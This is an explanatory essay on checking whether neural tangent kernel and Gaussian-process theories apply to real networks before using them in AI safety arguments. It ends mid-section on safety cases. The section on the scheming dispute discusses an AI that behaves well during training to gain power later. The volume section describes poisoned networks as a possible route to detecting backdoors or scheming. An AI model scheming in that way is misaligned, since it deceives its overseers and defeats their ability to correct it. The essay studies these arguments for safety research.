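# How to check that a theory applies to an AI system before relying on it in a safety argument

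## The neural tangent kernel and the conditions under which it describes a network

Mathematical theories of how neural networks learn hold under particular conditions, such as very large networks or very small training steps. A theory's regime of validity is the set of conditions under which its predictions hold to a stated accuracy. Some arguments that an AI system is safe or dangerous, including some about whether training tends to produce deceptive models, apply a result from such a theory to a real network. These arguments depend on the assumption, called the regime premise, that the network meets the theory's conditions. If the regime premise is false, the theorem is still true but no longer supports the argument.

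The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a good case to study because the theory is exact, its conditions are explicit, and researchers found within about three years where it stops describing the networks people use. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that, in the limit of infinite width, a network of the right kind learns in the same way as kernel regression, a simpler and older method. The network's internal features do not change during training in that limit, but they generally do in networks built for practical use.

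### Networks, training and kernel regression

A neural network computes an output f(x) from an input x by passing x through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Together, the activations of a hidden layer are the network's features, or its internal representation of the input. The number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, n. Training changes the network's weights, which form a single list θ.

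Training starts from random weights and uses a set of inputs X with targets Y. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the targets; the squared loss adds up the squared differences. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the step size. Because the output depends on products of weights in successive layers, the effect of a step depends on the current weights, and in general no formula gives the result of training.

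For kernel regression there is a formula. A kernel K(x, x′) is a measure of similarity between two inputs, which the user chooses in advance. The prediction at a new input x is

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

where K(X, X) is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs and K(x, X) is the row of similarities between the new input and each training input. The prediction is a weighted combination of the training targets, and the kernel sets the weights. The kernel therefore also fixes the method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well.

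### From gradient descent to a kernel

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, set out the derivation most plainly. Take a network with a single output and initial weights θ₀. For weights θ close to θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network by

g(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f₀(x) is the output before training, and the gradient ∇f₀(x) lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. Replacing f with g is called linearization. g is linear in the weights, but it can still fit curved functions of the input because ∇f₀(x) can depend nonlinearly on x.

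Now take one gradient step on the squared loss (with the customary factor of one half). Each training example xᵢ pushes the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its current error, so the weights move by −η Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ). Putting this movement into the Taylor expansion gives the change in the output at any input x, whether or not x is in the training set:

Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

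The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on another. Correcting an error on the first input also moves the output on the second if the gradients at the two inputs point the same way, but leaves it unchanged if they are perpendicular. The empirical NTK is the same quantity computed from the gradients of an actual finite network at a chosen point in training.

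So far the calculation is valid for any differentiable network, provided the steps are small. The trouble is that Θ depends on the weights, the weights move, and so Θ moves too. Suppose, though, that it keeps its initial value Θ₀. The outputs on the training set then obey a linear differential equation, and its solution after training time t is

fₜ(X) = Y + exp(−ηΘ₀t) (f₀(X) − Y)

The initial error decays exponentially, and each component of it decays at its own rate. Jacot and colleagues showed that the components along the kernel's largest eigenvalues (loosely, the patterns in the data that the kernel registers most strongly) disappear first, and they took this as a reason for stopping training early, before the network fits the noisier components. If training runs to the end and Θ₀(X, X) has an inverse, the prediction at a new input is

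f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ₀(x, X) Θ₀(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

This is the kernel regression formula again, applied to the gap between the targets and the untrained network's outputs. The result appeals to people who want to reason about what training produces because, given the kernel, the data and the initial outputs, they can write down the function the network will learn without having to train the network.

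### How the output can change when no single neuron does

Everything in the last two formulas depends on Θ staying where it started. In a very wide network it does, and the reason is a piece of arithmetic about large sums. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, work it through for a network with one hidden layer and a one-dimensional input:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

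The nonlinear function is φ, and the initial weights uᵢ and vᵢ are random numbers of size about 1. The factor 1/√n keeps the output from growing with n, since a sum of n random terms with mixed signs has a size of about √n.

One gradient step moves each neuron's activation by an amount proportional to its outgoing weight, vᵢ/√n. That movement is multiplied by the same weight when it reaches the output, so neuron i changes the output by an amount proportional to vᵢ²/n. Because a square is never negative, with a function like the ReLU the n contributions share a sign and add up to a total that does not shrink as n grows. With 10,000 neurons, each activation moves by roughly 0.01 and changes the output by roughly 0.0001, for a total change of roughly 1. If the contributions had random signs, the total would be nearer 0.01.

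Each outgoing weight also moves very little, but the combined effect of these changes on the output stays a fixed size. The term that multiplies the change in the outgoing weights by the change in the activations vanishes at a rate of 1/√n. Newly learned features would reach the output through this term, so in the limit the network can fit its training data while its features stay as they were at random initialization.

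Experiments show finite networks approaching this limit as their width grows. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks with ten different initializations at each of two widths. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown at width 500 and had hardly moved at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. They measured kernel drift, which is how far the empirical NTK moves from its starting value. The drift fell with width n at a rate closer to 1/n than to the 1/√n that their theorem guarantees. Both experiments used small problems and networks that the experimenters had set up to suit the theory.

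### What the theorem needs

The original theorem and the 2019 version have slightly different conditions, so anyone checking the premise that a network is in the regime the theory describes has to know which version the argument relies on.

| Condition | Jacot and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Hidden layers grow to infinity one after another | Hidden layers of equal width grow to infinity together |
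| Data | A fixed, finite dataset | A fixed, finite dataset on which the limiting kernel has no zero eigenvalue; inputs of bounded size |
| Initial weights | Independent Gaussian, with a factor 1/√n in each layer | The same; standard scaling also works if the learning rates are adjusted for width |
| Step size | Continuous time, meaning infinitely small steps | Learning rate below 2/(λmin + λmax), the extreme eigenvalues of the kernel |
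| Loss | Any for which the total training signal stays bounded | Squared loss for the main proof |
| Length of training | A bounded period | Any length |

Jacot and colleagues also assume fully connected layers and a smooth nonlinear function, though they add that smoothness seems to be needed only to simplify the proof. They used the ReLU in all their experiments, even though it has a corner at zero and so is not smooth.

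Under the 2019 conditions, the real network's outputs stay within a distance of order 1/√n of the linearized network's outputs throughout training, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Quadrupling the width n halves this bound. But the bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a numerical limit on the error at any given width, which a safety argument about a finite system needs.

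The NTK limit takes width to infinity while the dataset stays the same size. Lee and colleagues observed that the error of the linearization grows with the number of training examples, so a larger dataset needs a wider network to keep that error small. If width and dataset size grow in proportion, the limit is different, and Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) derive theories of feature learning for it in *Lecture notes*. A very wide network trained on a very large dataset may therefore be no nearer to the NTK limit than a narrower network trained on less data.

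The scaling condition affects how a network trains. Jacot and colleagues point out that a network can represent the same functions with or without the factors of 1/√n, but the factors change the size of the gradients, and at large width they greatly reduce the influence of the connection weights during training. The theory also depends on the optimizer. The 2018 proof concerns plain gradient descent, whereas many large networks are trained with adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight according to its past gradients. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) derives infinite-width limits for adaptive methods, one of the neural tangent kind and one with feature learning. An argument about a network trained with Adam has to use that later theory or show that the difference in optimizer does not affect its conclusion.

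### The neural network Gaussian process

The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) is a second infinite-width theory that often appears alongside the NTK and is easily confused with it. The NNGP is the distribution over functions computed by a very wide network with random, untrained weights. The network's output at any input is a sum of many small random contributions, so by the central limit theorem it has a Gaussian distribution, and its outputs at several inputs are jointly Gaussian. The NNGP's kernel is the average of f₀(x) f₀(x′) over random initializations. Researchers had long known the result for one hidden layer, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) derived it for deep networks.

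To make predictions, one treats the NNGP as a prior and conditions it on the training data by Bayes' rule. The average prediction is given by the kernel regression formula with the NNGP kernel in place of K. Training only the last layer of a very wide network to convergence gives the same predictions. The NTK instead describes gradient descent on all the layers. It is the sum of the NNGP kernel, which accounts for the last layer's learning, and a term for the layers below.

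The difference between the NNGP and the NTK matters when an argument treats a trained network as a random draw from the functions that fit the data. Conditioning the NNGP on the data gives exactly this kind of random draw. Training all layers of an infinitely wide network by gradient descent also gives a Gaussian distribution of outputs over random initializations, but Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that this distribution is not, in general, the Bayesian posterior of any probabilistic model. They trained an ensemble of 100 networks of width 8,192 and found that the outputs followed the NTK prediction closely and differed noticeably from the NNGP's. An argument based on the NNGP therefore also needs the premise that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian updating, even when the network is wide enough for either theory.

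Neither theory accounts for substantial feature learning. Helias and colleagues write that internal representations in the NNGP do not depend on the training targets. The NTK allows only small movements of the weights.

### Lazy and rich training, 2018 to 2021

The NTK result appeared while several groups were proving that very large networks can reach zero training error with their weights hardly moving, which raised the question of whether this explained deep learning in general. Lee and colleagues compared a wide residual network, an image-recognition design with 1,024 channels per layer, with its own linearization on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The two stayed close throughout training. Lee and colleagues suggest, as a carefully hedged regime premise, that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks may be operating in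 the regime", while allowing that some layers of modern networks may be far from it.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the phenomenon and disputed how widely it applies. In the lazy regime, the linearization stays accurate to the end of training, and the kernel and the internal features barely change. Their main point was that width as such does not cause this. Almost any smooth model whose initial output is zero becomes lazy when its output is multiplied by a large constant, because very small movements of the weights are then enough to fit the targets, and the gradients barely change over so short a distance. Great width combined with the 1/√n factor has the same effect, even if nobody intended it. With a factor of 1/n instead, a network with one hidden layer does not become lazy however wide it is.

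They then tested how well lazy networks perform. In an expanded version of the paper, a widened VGG-11, a standard image classifier, scored 89.7% on CIFAR-10 test images when trained normally and 61.7% when forced into the lazy regime. A widened residual network scored 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of this gap is unrelated to feature learning, because the linearized problem was numerically hard to solve and the lazy networks fitted only 61% and 55% of their training images. Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4% without the usual enlargement of the training set, which is still well below the normally trained networks. They did not deny that networks become lazy as they grow without bound under standard initialization. They claimed that the networks that perform well are far from that limit, which is compatible with the close match that Lee and colleagues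 had found in very wide networks with small learning rates.

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) gave the opposite of lazy training its usual name, the rich regime. In this regime, also called the feature-learning regime, the kernel and the internal features change substantially. Using simple models that can be analysed completely, the paper showed that the scale of the initial weights moves training from one regime to the other, and that the two regimes can have different inductive biases, meaning different preferences among functions that fit the data. The bias of rich training need not match that of any kernel. Arguments about how a network will behave on new inputs usually depend on this bias, so a theory of the wrong regime can give the wrong prediction even when both theories agree on the training set.

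Yang and Hu showed that whether an infinitely wide network trains in the lazy regime depends on how it is scaled. They considered every way of scaling the multiplier on each layer's weights, the initial size of the weights, and the learning rate by powers of the width. They excluded scalings under which values grow without bound or the function never changes. Each remaining scaling has an infinite-width limit in which training either changes the features or follows a fixed kernel, never both. The proof covers two types of nonlinear function (one a smoothed ReLU) and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. In the one-hidden-layer example, a single step at width n moves each activation by about 1/√n under the NTK scaling and by an amount that does not shrink with width under the feature-learning scaling.

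The scaling Yang and Hu recommend, the maximal update parametrization or μP, lets every layer learn as much as it can without instability. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) extends the result to transformers, the architecture of current language models, and to optimizers such as Adam. Within the family, μP is the only stable scaling that meets the paper's condition for feature learning. As the width n goes to infinity, the default scaling in common software leads to the kernel limit, because its learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/n to keep training stable. Yang and Hu stress that finite networks with default settings do learn features.

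Yang and Hu's experiments show how much results can depend on the choice of limit. Word2Vec learns a list of numbers for each word, and a standard test uses these lists to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". In the NTK limit the lists stay random, so the answer is a blind guess among 71,291 words in one dataset and 142,276 in the other, and accuracy is practically zero. The μP limit scores 43% and 56%. The NTK limit was almost certain to fail this test, because the test uses the learned features directly. A fairer comparison is recognizing handwritten characters from a single example of each, where the trained output layer carries over to the new task. On that task the μP limit reached 66% and the NTK of a ReLU network 48%, while chance is 20%. Yang and Hu also proved that in the kernel limit, once a new output layer replaces the old one, pretraining on one task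 gives no advantage on the next over starting from random weights. Pretraining does help in practice, which is evidence against the kernel limit as a description of the networks that benefit from it.

### From the limit to a given network

*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) places the two regimes at the ends of a scale of "richness", which measures how much the hidden representations move during training. Behaviour changes smoothly along this scale at finite width and jumps only in the infinite-width limit. A real system can therefore be somewhat lazy, and close enough to the kernel theory for one purpose but not for another.

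More recent literature still accepts the lazy-regime theorems as mathematics but claims less for them as explanations of practice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that such a theorem may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning, and asks that each theory's assumptions stay visible next to its conclusions. Stating the assumptions does not show whether a particular network satisfies them. Neither width nor architecture is enough to tell, because networks of the same width can be in either regime, and Lee and colleagues and Chizat and colleagues reached opposite conclusions using networks of the same family under different settings. This leaves open how to tell which regime a trained system was in when its size is known but the record of its training may be incomplete.

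## Safety arguments that borrow kernel and Gaussian-process models of training

A large network can represent many different functions that fit its training data equally well, and some of them would behave badly on new inputs. Several AI safety arguments depend on which of these functions training tends to select, and some of these arguments use the infinite-width theories to predict this. People who make or dispute these arguments do not always state the premise that the network is in the regime the theories describe.

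### Training as random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, supplied the main evidence that training resembles a random draw. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of the training data. For a function f that makes no errors on a training set S, they compared two probabilities:

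- P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that training from random initial weights ends at f.
- P_B(f | S) is the probability that a network with random, untrained weights computes f, given that it makes no errors on S.

In principle one could find P_B by drawing random weights over and over, discarding every network that makes a mistake on S, and counting the functions that remain. Bayes' rule expresses this as

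P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here P(f) is the share of the initial weight distribution that produces f, which people in this debate call the function's volume. P(S) is the total volume of the functions that fit S. Since P(S) is the same for every f, the ranking of functions depends only on their volumes. If P_SGD and P_B agree, the network's inductive bias is already present in its architecture and initial weights, and SGD adds little to it.

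Mingard and colleagues made functions countable by using two-class problems and identifying each function with its labels on a small test set. With 100 test images, about 10³⁰ functions fit the training data perfectly. They estimated P_SGD by training between 10,000 and a million networks from different random initial weights and counting how often each labelling came up. They usually stopped training each network at the first pass through the data with no training errors.

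Drawing random weights until a network classifies 10,000 images correctly would take far too long, so they estimated P_B with the NNGP, the distribution over functions that an infinitely wide random network gives. For the squared loss, they conditioned the NNGP on the training data, drew outputs for the test images, and read positive outputs as one class and the rest as the other. For the cross-entropy loss, which is more common in classification, they had to use a less accurate approximation. They used fairly wide layers to keep the networks close to the NNGP limit. Their estimate of P_B therefore assumes that the network is close to this limit, and anyone who applies the result to a different network has to check that assumption again.

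In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. A million training runs and a million NNGP draws had 913 functions in common. These functions accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the draws. A few tens of functions, the same ones in both samples, made up 90% of the probability. For the most probable functions, P_SGD and P_B typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the NNGP. Mingard and colleagues also found strong, though often looser, correlations for a convolutional network on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several adaptive optimizers, including Adam.

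The agreement weakened when the data had less structure. After the experimenters randomized 20% of the training labels, only 24.3% of training runs ended at functions that also appeared in the NNGP sample, although those functions covered 99.3% of the NNGP's probability. The average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the NNGP. Mingard and colleagues explain that noisy labels make the volumes of competing functions more similar, so other influences on training matter more.

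Although the NTK models gradient descent directly, it matched SGD less well than the NNGP did. On the original digits, the functions found with the NTK covered only 65.8% of the SGD sample's probability. Mingard and colleagues called this surprising and suggested that the NTK's infinitely small learning rate might be the cause. In 2019, Lee and colleagues had found that the NTK matched their very wide networks better than the NNGP did. The two experiments measured different things, but together they show that neither theory should be the default choice.

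Mingard and colleagues wanted to explain why networks generalize at all, so a factor of ten is negligible next to the 30 orders of magnitude in their main experiment. Safety arguments often concern rare outcomes, where smaller discrepancies matter. In the main experiment, 2.3% of the training runs, or about 23,000 networks, ended at functions that never appeared in a million NNGP draws. In networks trained with Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The comparison also covers only functions common enough to appear in a sample. Mingard and colleagues write that they can only conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern for functions with high error.

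Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the paper, presented the result in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers. He argued that predicting how AI systems will behave in new situations requires understanding their inductive bias. One of his examples was the risk of mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, possibly not the intended one. If the sampling picture holds, the chance that training finds a harmful function is roughly that function's share of the total volume of functions that fit the data. To lower that chance, a developer would have to change the architecture, the initial weights or the data, because changing the optimizer would make little difference.

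That conclusion would change if the network learned features. The NNGP would no longer give the probability that training finds a given function, because SGD could favour functions that learned features make easy to reach, even if random weights almost never produce them. The choice of optimizer and learning rate could then matter a great deal for safety.

### Large volumes and simple functions

To get from volume to behaviour, the argument needs to establish which functions have large volumes. Mingard and colleagues use a result from algorithmic information theory, where the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest computer program that computes f. Under fairly general conditions, a bound that goes back to Leonid Levin applies:

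P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

The constant c does not depend on f. The bound holds because a function that fills a large volume is easy to specify. If f fills a share p of the weight space, a code of about log₂(1/p) bits can pick it out, given a fixed description of how weights produce functions. A function that fills a thousandth of the space needs only about 10 bits beyond that description, so it cannot be very complex. The argument is rigorous for a finite set of possible weights and is a guide for real networks.

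The bound limits volume only from above. A writer who uses the name interstice drew out the consequence in the comments under a 2021 Alignment Forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, by separating two claims:

- Claim A: every function with a large volume is simple.
- Claim B: every simple function has a large volume.

The Levin bound supports claim A but is not evidence for or against claim B. Claim A would hold even for a method that could learn only straight lines. Mingard and colleagues point out that the bound also holds when every function has the same volume, so the evidence that volumes are very unequal has to come from experiments and from proofs about particular networks. Mingard accepted the distinction between the two claims in the comments under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a May 2021 summary of his research for alignment readers. He wrote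 that he and his co-authors claim only A, and he cited a counterexample to B that Skalse had discussed. The counterexample is the identity function, which copies its input to its output. It is very simple as a program but has a small volume in a standard network.

A full simplicity prior needs both claims to hold. It has to give every function of complexity C a share of at least about exp(−βC), for some constant β. This lower limit guarantees that a learner will find any simple rule after a limited number of mistakes, because the data rule out competing functions and a rule that started with a reasonable share soon makes up most of what remains. If only claim A holds, some simple rules may start with shares so small that the learner would not find them with any realistic amount of data.

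An argument that one particular harmful function is too complex to arise by chance can use claim A. An argument that training will find a policy because it is simple needs claim B, whether the policy is the intended one or a deceptive one. Claim A limits the volume of each function separately, so a large enough class of harmful functions can still have a large total volume even if every function in it is complex.

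An argument that relies on simplicity also has to use the same measure of it throughout. In a comment on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the experiments do not concern Kolmogorov complexity, which counts every computable way of compressing a function. The experiments use narrower measures, and Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best one here. The 2021 paper uses the fraction of test inputs for which a small change to the input flips the label. A policy can be a short program and still be complex by this measure.

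A network that learns suitable features may learn a simple function even if the NNGP assigns that function a tiny volume. A tiny volume therefore does not show that the trained network lacks the corresponding behaviour.

### The objection from transfer learning

The post by interstice objects to using the NTK and NNGP limits as models of real networks because neither limit includes feature learning. In both limits, a neuron that detects cars would have to exist by luck in the random network, which is extremely unlikely for such a complicated feature. Real networks do develop such neurons, and engineers rely on them in transfer learning, where a network trained on one task needs relatively little data to learn another. Since drawing a very wide network at random is equivalent to using the NNGP, interstice doubted that Mingard and colleagues' result would extend to the complex models and tasks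 that matter for safety.

In the comments, Wentworth first objected that the argument considered a single gradient step, whereas training takes many. interstice answered that Jacot and colleagues had proved the result for any number of steps. Wentworth accepted the proof but doubted the interpretation, because the features that matter might be combinations of many neurons, and such a combination can change noticeably even if each neuron barely moves. He also thought the kernel models captured everything important about performance on the original task. If they could not transfer, transfer learning would have to work for completely different reasons from ordinary learning, and he found that less plausible than that the theorem had been misread.

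interstice conceded part of this. Some combinations of neurons do change in the limit, and pretraining does move the point from which the next task starts. But the kernel stays fixed, so the only thing that carries over is the old function's outputs. Eyes may help with both tasks, but pretraining helps only if eyes also relate to the answer in the same way in both. If the second task reverses the sign of the target, the same transfer does harm.

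Wentworth had found a study that seemed to show transfer with the NTK, but interstice read it and reported that the kernel was computed only after the network had been trained in the ordinary way. interstice also cited a comparison in which the empirical NTK solution was less accurate than SGD by 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 13 on the CIFAR picture dataset and 18 on part of ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs. Widening the networks narrowed the gap but did not close it. Wentworth wrote that this evidence moved him "moderately" towards the view that NTK models do not learn features.

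Mingard replied, in the comments under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what the Gaussian process is for. He uses it to measure the volumes of functions near the initial weights, which does not require it to learn features. He then argued that features are not what makes networks generalize. Freezing all the layers but the last at random values, sampling the last layer at random, and keeping only the networks that fit the data gives, over many repetitions, the same distribution of functions as sampling every layer, provided each frozen start counts in proportion to how often its last layer fits. Adjusting the early layers therefore does not improve a random sampler's inductive bias. On this view, real networks learn features because their layers are too narrow to represent the target function otherwise. ImageNet pictures have about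 200,000 input values, while the layers of a common image classifier are at least a hundred times narrower.

interstice replied that this reasoning covers networks sampled at random and assumes the point in dispute when applied to SGD. SGD can build one neuron that detects cars. The NNGP has to imitate that neuron with a huge weighted sum of random features that agrees with it on the training images, and the sum may well fail on new ones. interstice admitted that this was partly conjecture. Mingard also called his own view a conjecture, and said he would accept it only after a rigorous comparison between finite networks sampled at random and the same networks trained by SGD. He had suggested that even very wide networks might learn features under random sampling, but interstice later found a paper proving that in the infinite-width limit the weights keep their initial distribution in every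 layer except the last.

Another commenter, who had used the same Gaussian-process methods, pointed out that one kind of transfer needs no feature learning: conditioning the NNGP on a large dataset and using the result as the prior for a smaller one. The commenter knew of no evidence that trained networks consistently beat the matching NNGP by a wide margin, but acknowledged that the tasks tested so far were too small to settle the question.

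If Mingard is right, a network with learned features still has roughly the inductive bias that the NNGP predicts, and only conclusions about its internal workings need revision. But if interstice is right, predictions about its behaviour on new inputs also fail, as does any safety argument that depends on them.

### The NNGP in the dispute over scheming

In 2024 the same models became part of an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power and pursue its own goals later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had given a counting argument for expecting scheming. An AI system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so SGD should select a schemer, other things equal.

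Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with an argument of the same form that reaches a false conclusion: far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, so neural networks should always memorize and never generalize. In the digits experiment of Mingard and colleagues, only about one in 10²⁵ of the 10³⁰ functions that fit the training data makes three or fewer errors on the 100 test images, yet the trained networks averaged fewer than two errors. Counting every function equally fails to predict this result because it ignores the enormous differences in the functions' volumes.

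In the comments, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has defended a version of the counting argument, agreed that counting functions is unsound. He said the argument should instead count algorithms, weighted by the prior closest to deep learning that is still simple enough to reason about. Belrose replied that the NNGP is exactly such a prior, and that using the NTK to simulate training, perhaps with corrections for finite width, could make it more realistic. Hubinger said he likes this kind of counting argument, but warned that it is hard to connect the low-level properties of such a prior to something as high-level as deception. Belrose said she had never seen an NNGP counting argument and challenged him to produce one.

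In another comment, Belrose wrote that under weak assumptions the NNGP is biased toward lower-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. She thought this "cuts against scheming" and planned to publish the argument within a month or two. Nobody appears to have published an NNGP counting argument since, for or against scheming.

Mingard and colleagues' treatment of test errors shows what estimating the probability of scheming would involve. They multiplied the number of functions with a given number of errors by the average NNGP probability of those functions. With correct labels, the higher average probability of low-error functions outweighed the far greater number of high-error ones. With 20% or 50% of the labels randomized, it did not, and functions with more errors dominated. A similar calculation for scheming would require specifying which functions count as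 schemers and then finding their total probability. Test labels determine what counts as an error, but there is no similar rule for deception, because a schemer and an honest model can give the same outputs on every input a tester tries.

Belrose and Hubinger both treated the NNGP as a reasonable stand-in for real training, and in their exchange they did not examine whether it describes the large language models at issue. If those models learn features, the preference for low-frequency functions is a property of random networks that training may strengthen, weaken or reverse. Belrose's conclusion that the prior counts against scheming would then lose its support, as would any future argument for scheming built on the same prior.

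### Measuring volume in finite networks

The idea that volume explains generalization does not depend on infinite width. The volume hypothesis, named in a 2022 paper by Chiang and colleagues, holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalize badly. SGD would then find good solutions mainly because there are more of them. This could be true of a network in the rich regime, and researchers have begun to test it without the NNGP.

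In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the probability that randomly initialized weights would behave like a given trained network. They moved from the trained weights in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the network's output probabilities changed by more than a small threshold. They then used these distances to estimate the volume of the region within that threshold. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated the probability at about one in 10^360,000,000. The simplest version of the method can underestimate the probability by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling more often in directions where the behaviour changes slowly, but they say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true values.

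Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, once normally and once with an extra penalty that pushed it to do badly on a separate set of images. The "poisoned" network still fitted its training data, but it generalized worse and had a smaller volume. The difference in volume showed up even without the images used for the poisoning, and they hope that such estimates can eventually help detect backdoors or scheming. The experiment links bad generalization to small volume, but it does not show how often ordinary training would reach either network, because the penalty forced one of the outcomes.

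Scherlis and Belrose consider the strongest form of the hypothesis, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, "likely false" for real networks. Gradient descent moves faster along steep directions of the loss than along shallow ones, so it does not spread evenly within a region of good solutions. They endorse a weaker version, in which the probability that training ends in a given region is proportional to that region's volume. Their measurement includes whatever features the network has learned, so feature learning does not invalidate it. However, feature learning could overturn the further conclusion that training is unlikely to produce a behaviour with a small volume.

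*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) came closer to the comparison Mingard had asked for. Earlier tests had disagreed. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and these networks generalized worse than those trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular physics to estimate volumes on larger datasets and mostly found support for the hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues suspected the amount of data explained the difference.

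They used small convolutional networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. A program moved through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time and kept a running estimate of how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. It avoided combinations it had already visited often, which let it reach the extremely rare networks that fit all the training data. Randomly sampling one of those networks would almost certainly give the most common test accuracy among them. The table shows this accuracy for the simplest of their three architectures, next to the accuracy after training by gradient descent on the whole dataset and by SGD.

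| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow, which would reconcile the earlier results. The advantage shrank mostly between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, it grew slightly in three of the six combinations of architecture and dataset. With 600 digit images, random sampling in the simplest network still made about twice as many errors as gradient descent (25.0% against 11.5%). Pakman and colleagues caution that they did not set out to model large-scale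 training, and that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones.

These results partly support both sides of the 2021 exchange. Volume accounts for much of the accuracy in these networks, but gradient training adds something that random sampling lacks. The experiment does not show whether this comes from learned features or from another effect of the optimizer. A safety argument that treats training as a random draw would hold only if the gap between random sampling and gradient training were small for the behaviour it concerns, and average test accuracy gives little information about rare behaviours.

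## Writing out the argument so that each assumption can be tested

The people who argued about Gaussian processes in 2021 disagreed less about the mathematics than about whether it described trained networks, and what would follow for safety if it did. An argument that keeps these matters apart is easier to check, so the first step is to write it as three claims:

- The theorem: any system that meets certain conditions has property C.
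- The regime premise: this system meets those conditions closely enough to have property C.
- The safety link: if this system has property C, it is safe in some stated respect.

An argument that a system is dangerous has the same form with a different last line.

A proof supports only the theorem. It concerns mathematical objects that meet the conditions by definition, so someone still has to show that a company's network meets them. Even a computer-checked proof, which removes any doubt about the theorem, leaves the regime premise and the safety link as uncertain as before. The words "closely enough" also need their own support, either from an error bound with known constants or from a measurement of the difference. How large a difference is acceptable depends on the safety conclusion.

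### Where the three parts sit in a safety case

Engineers in other industries have a standard form for such arguments, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

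In Claims Arguments Evidence, a common notation, claims are statements about the world, evidence supports them, and arguments explain why the evidence is good enough. A claim that nobody justifies counts as an assumption. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists formal analysis as one possible source of evidence, along with testing, the design, the development process and prior experience.

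*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes five standard steps, or blocks, for building the argument. Each step can carry a side-claim, which states why the step is allowed. Suppose the claim at the top is that the controller of a robot arm is safe. A theory-based case for it would run downward like this:

1. Concretion gives a vague claim a precise meaning. "Safe" becomes "never commands more than 24 volts", and the safety link is the side-claim that commands below 24 volts cannot hurt anyone.
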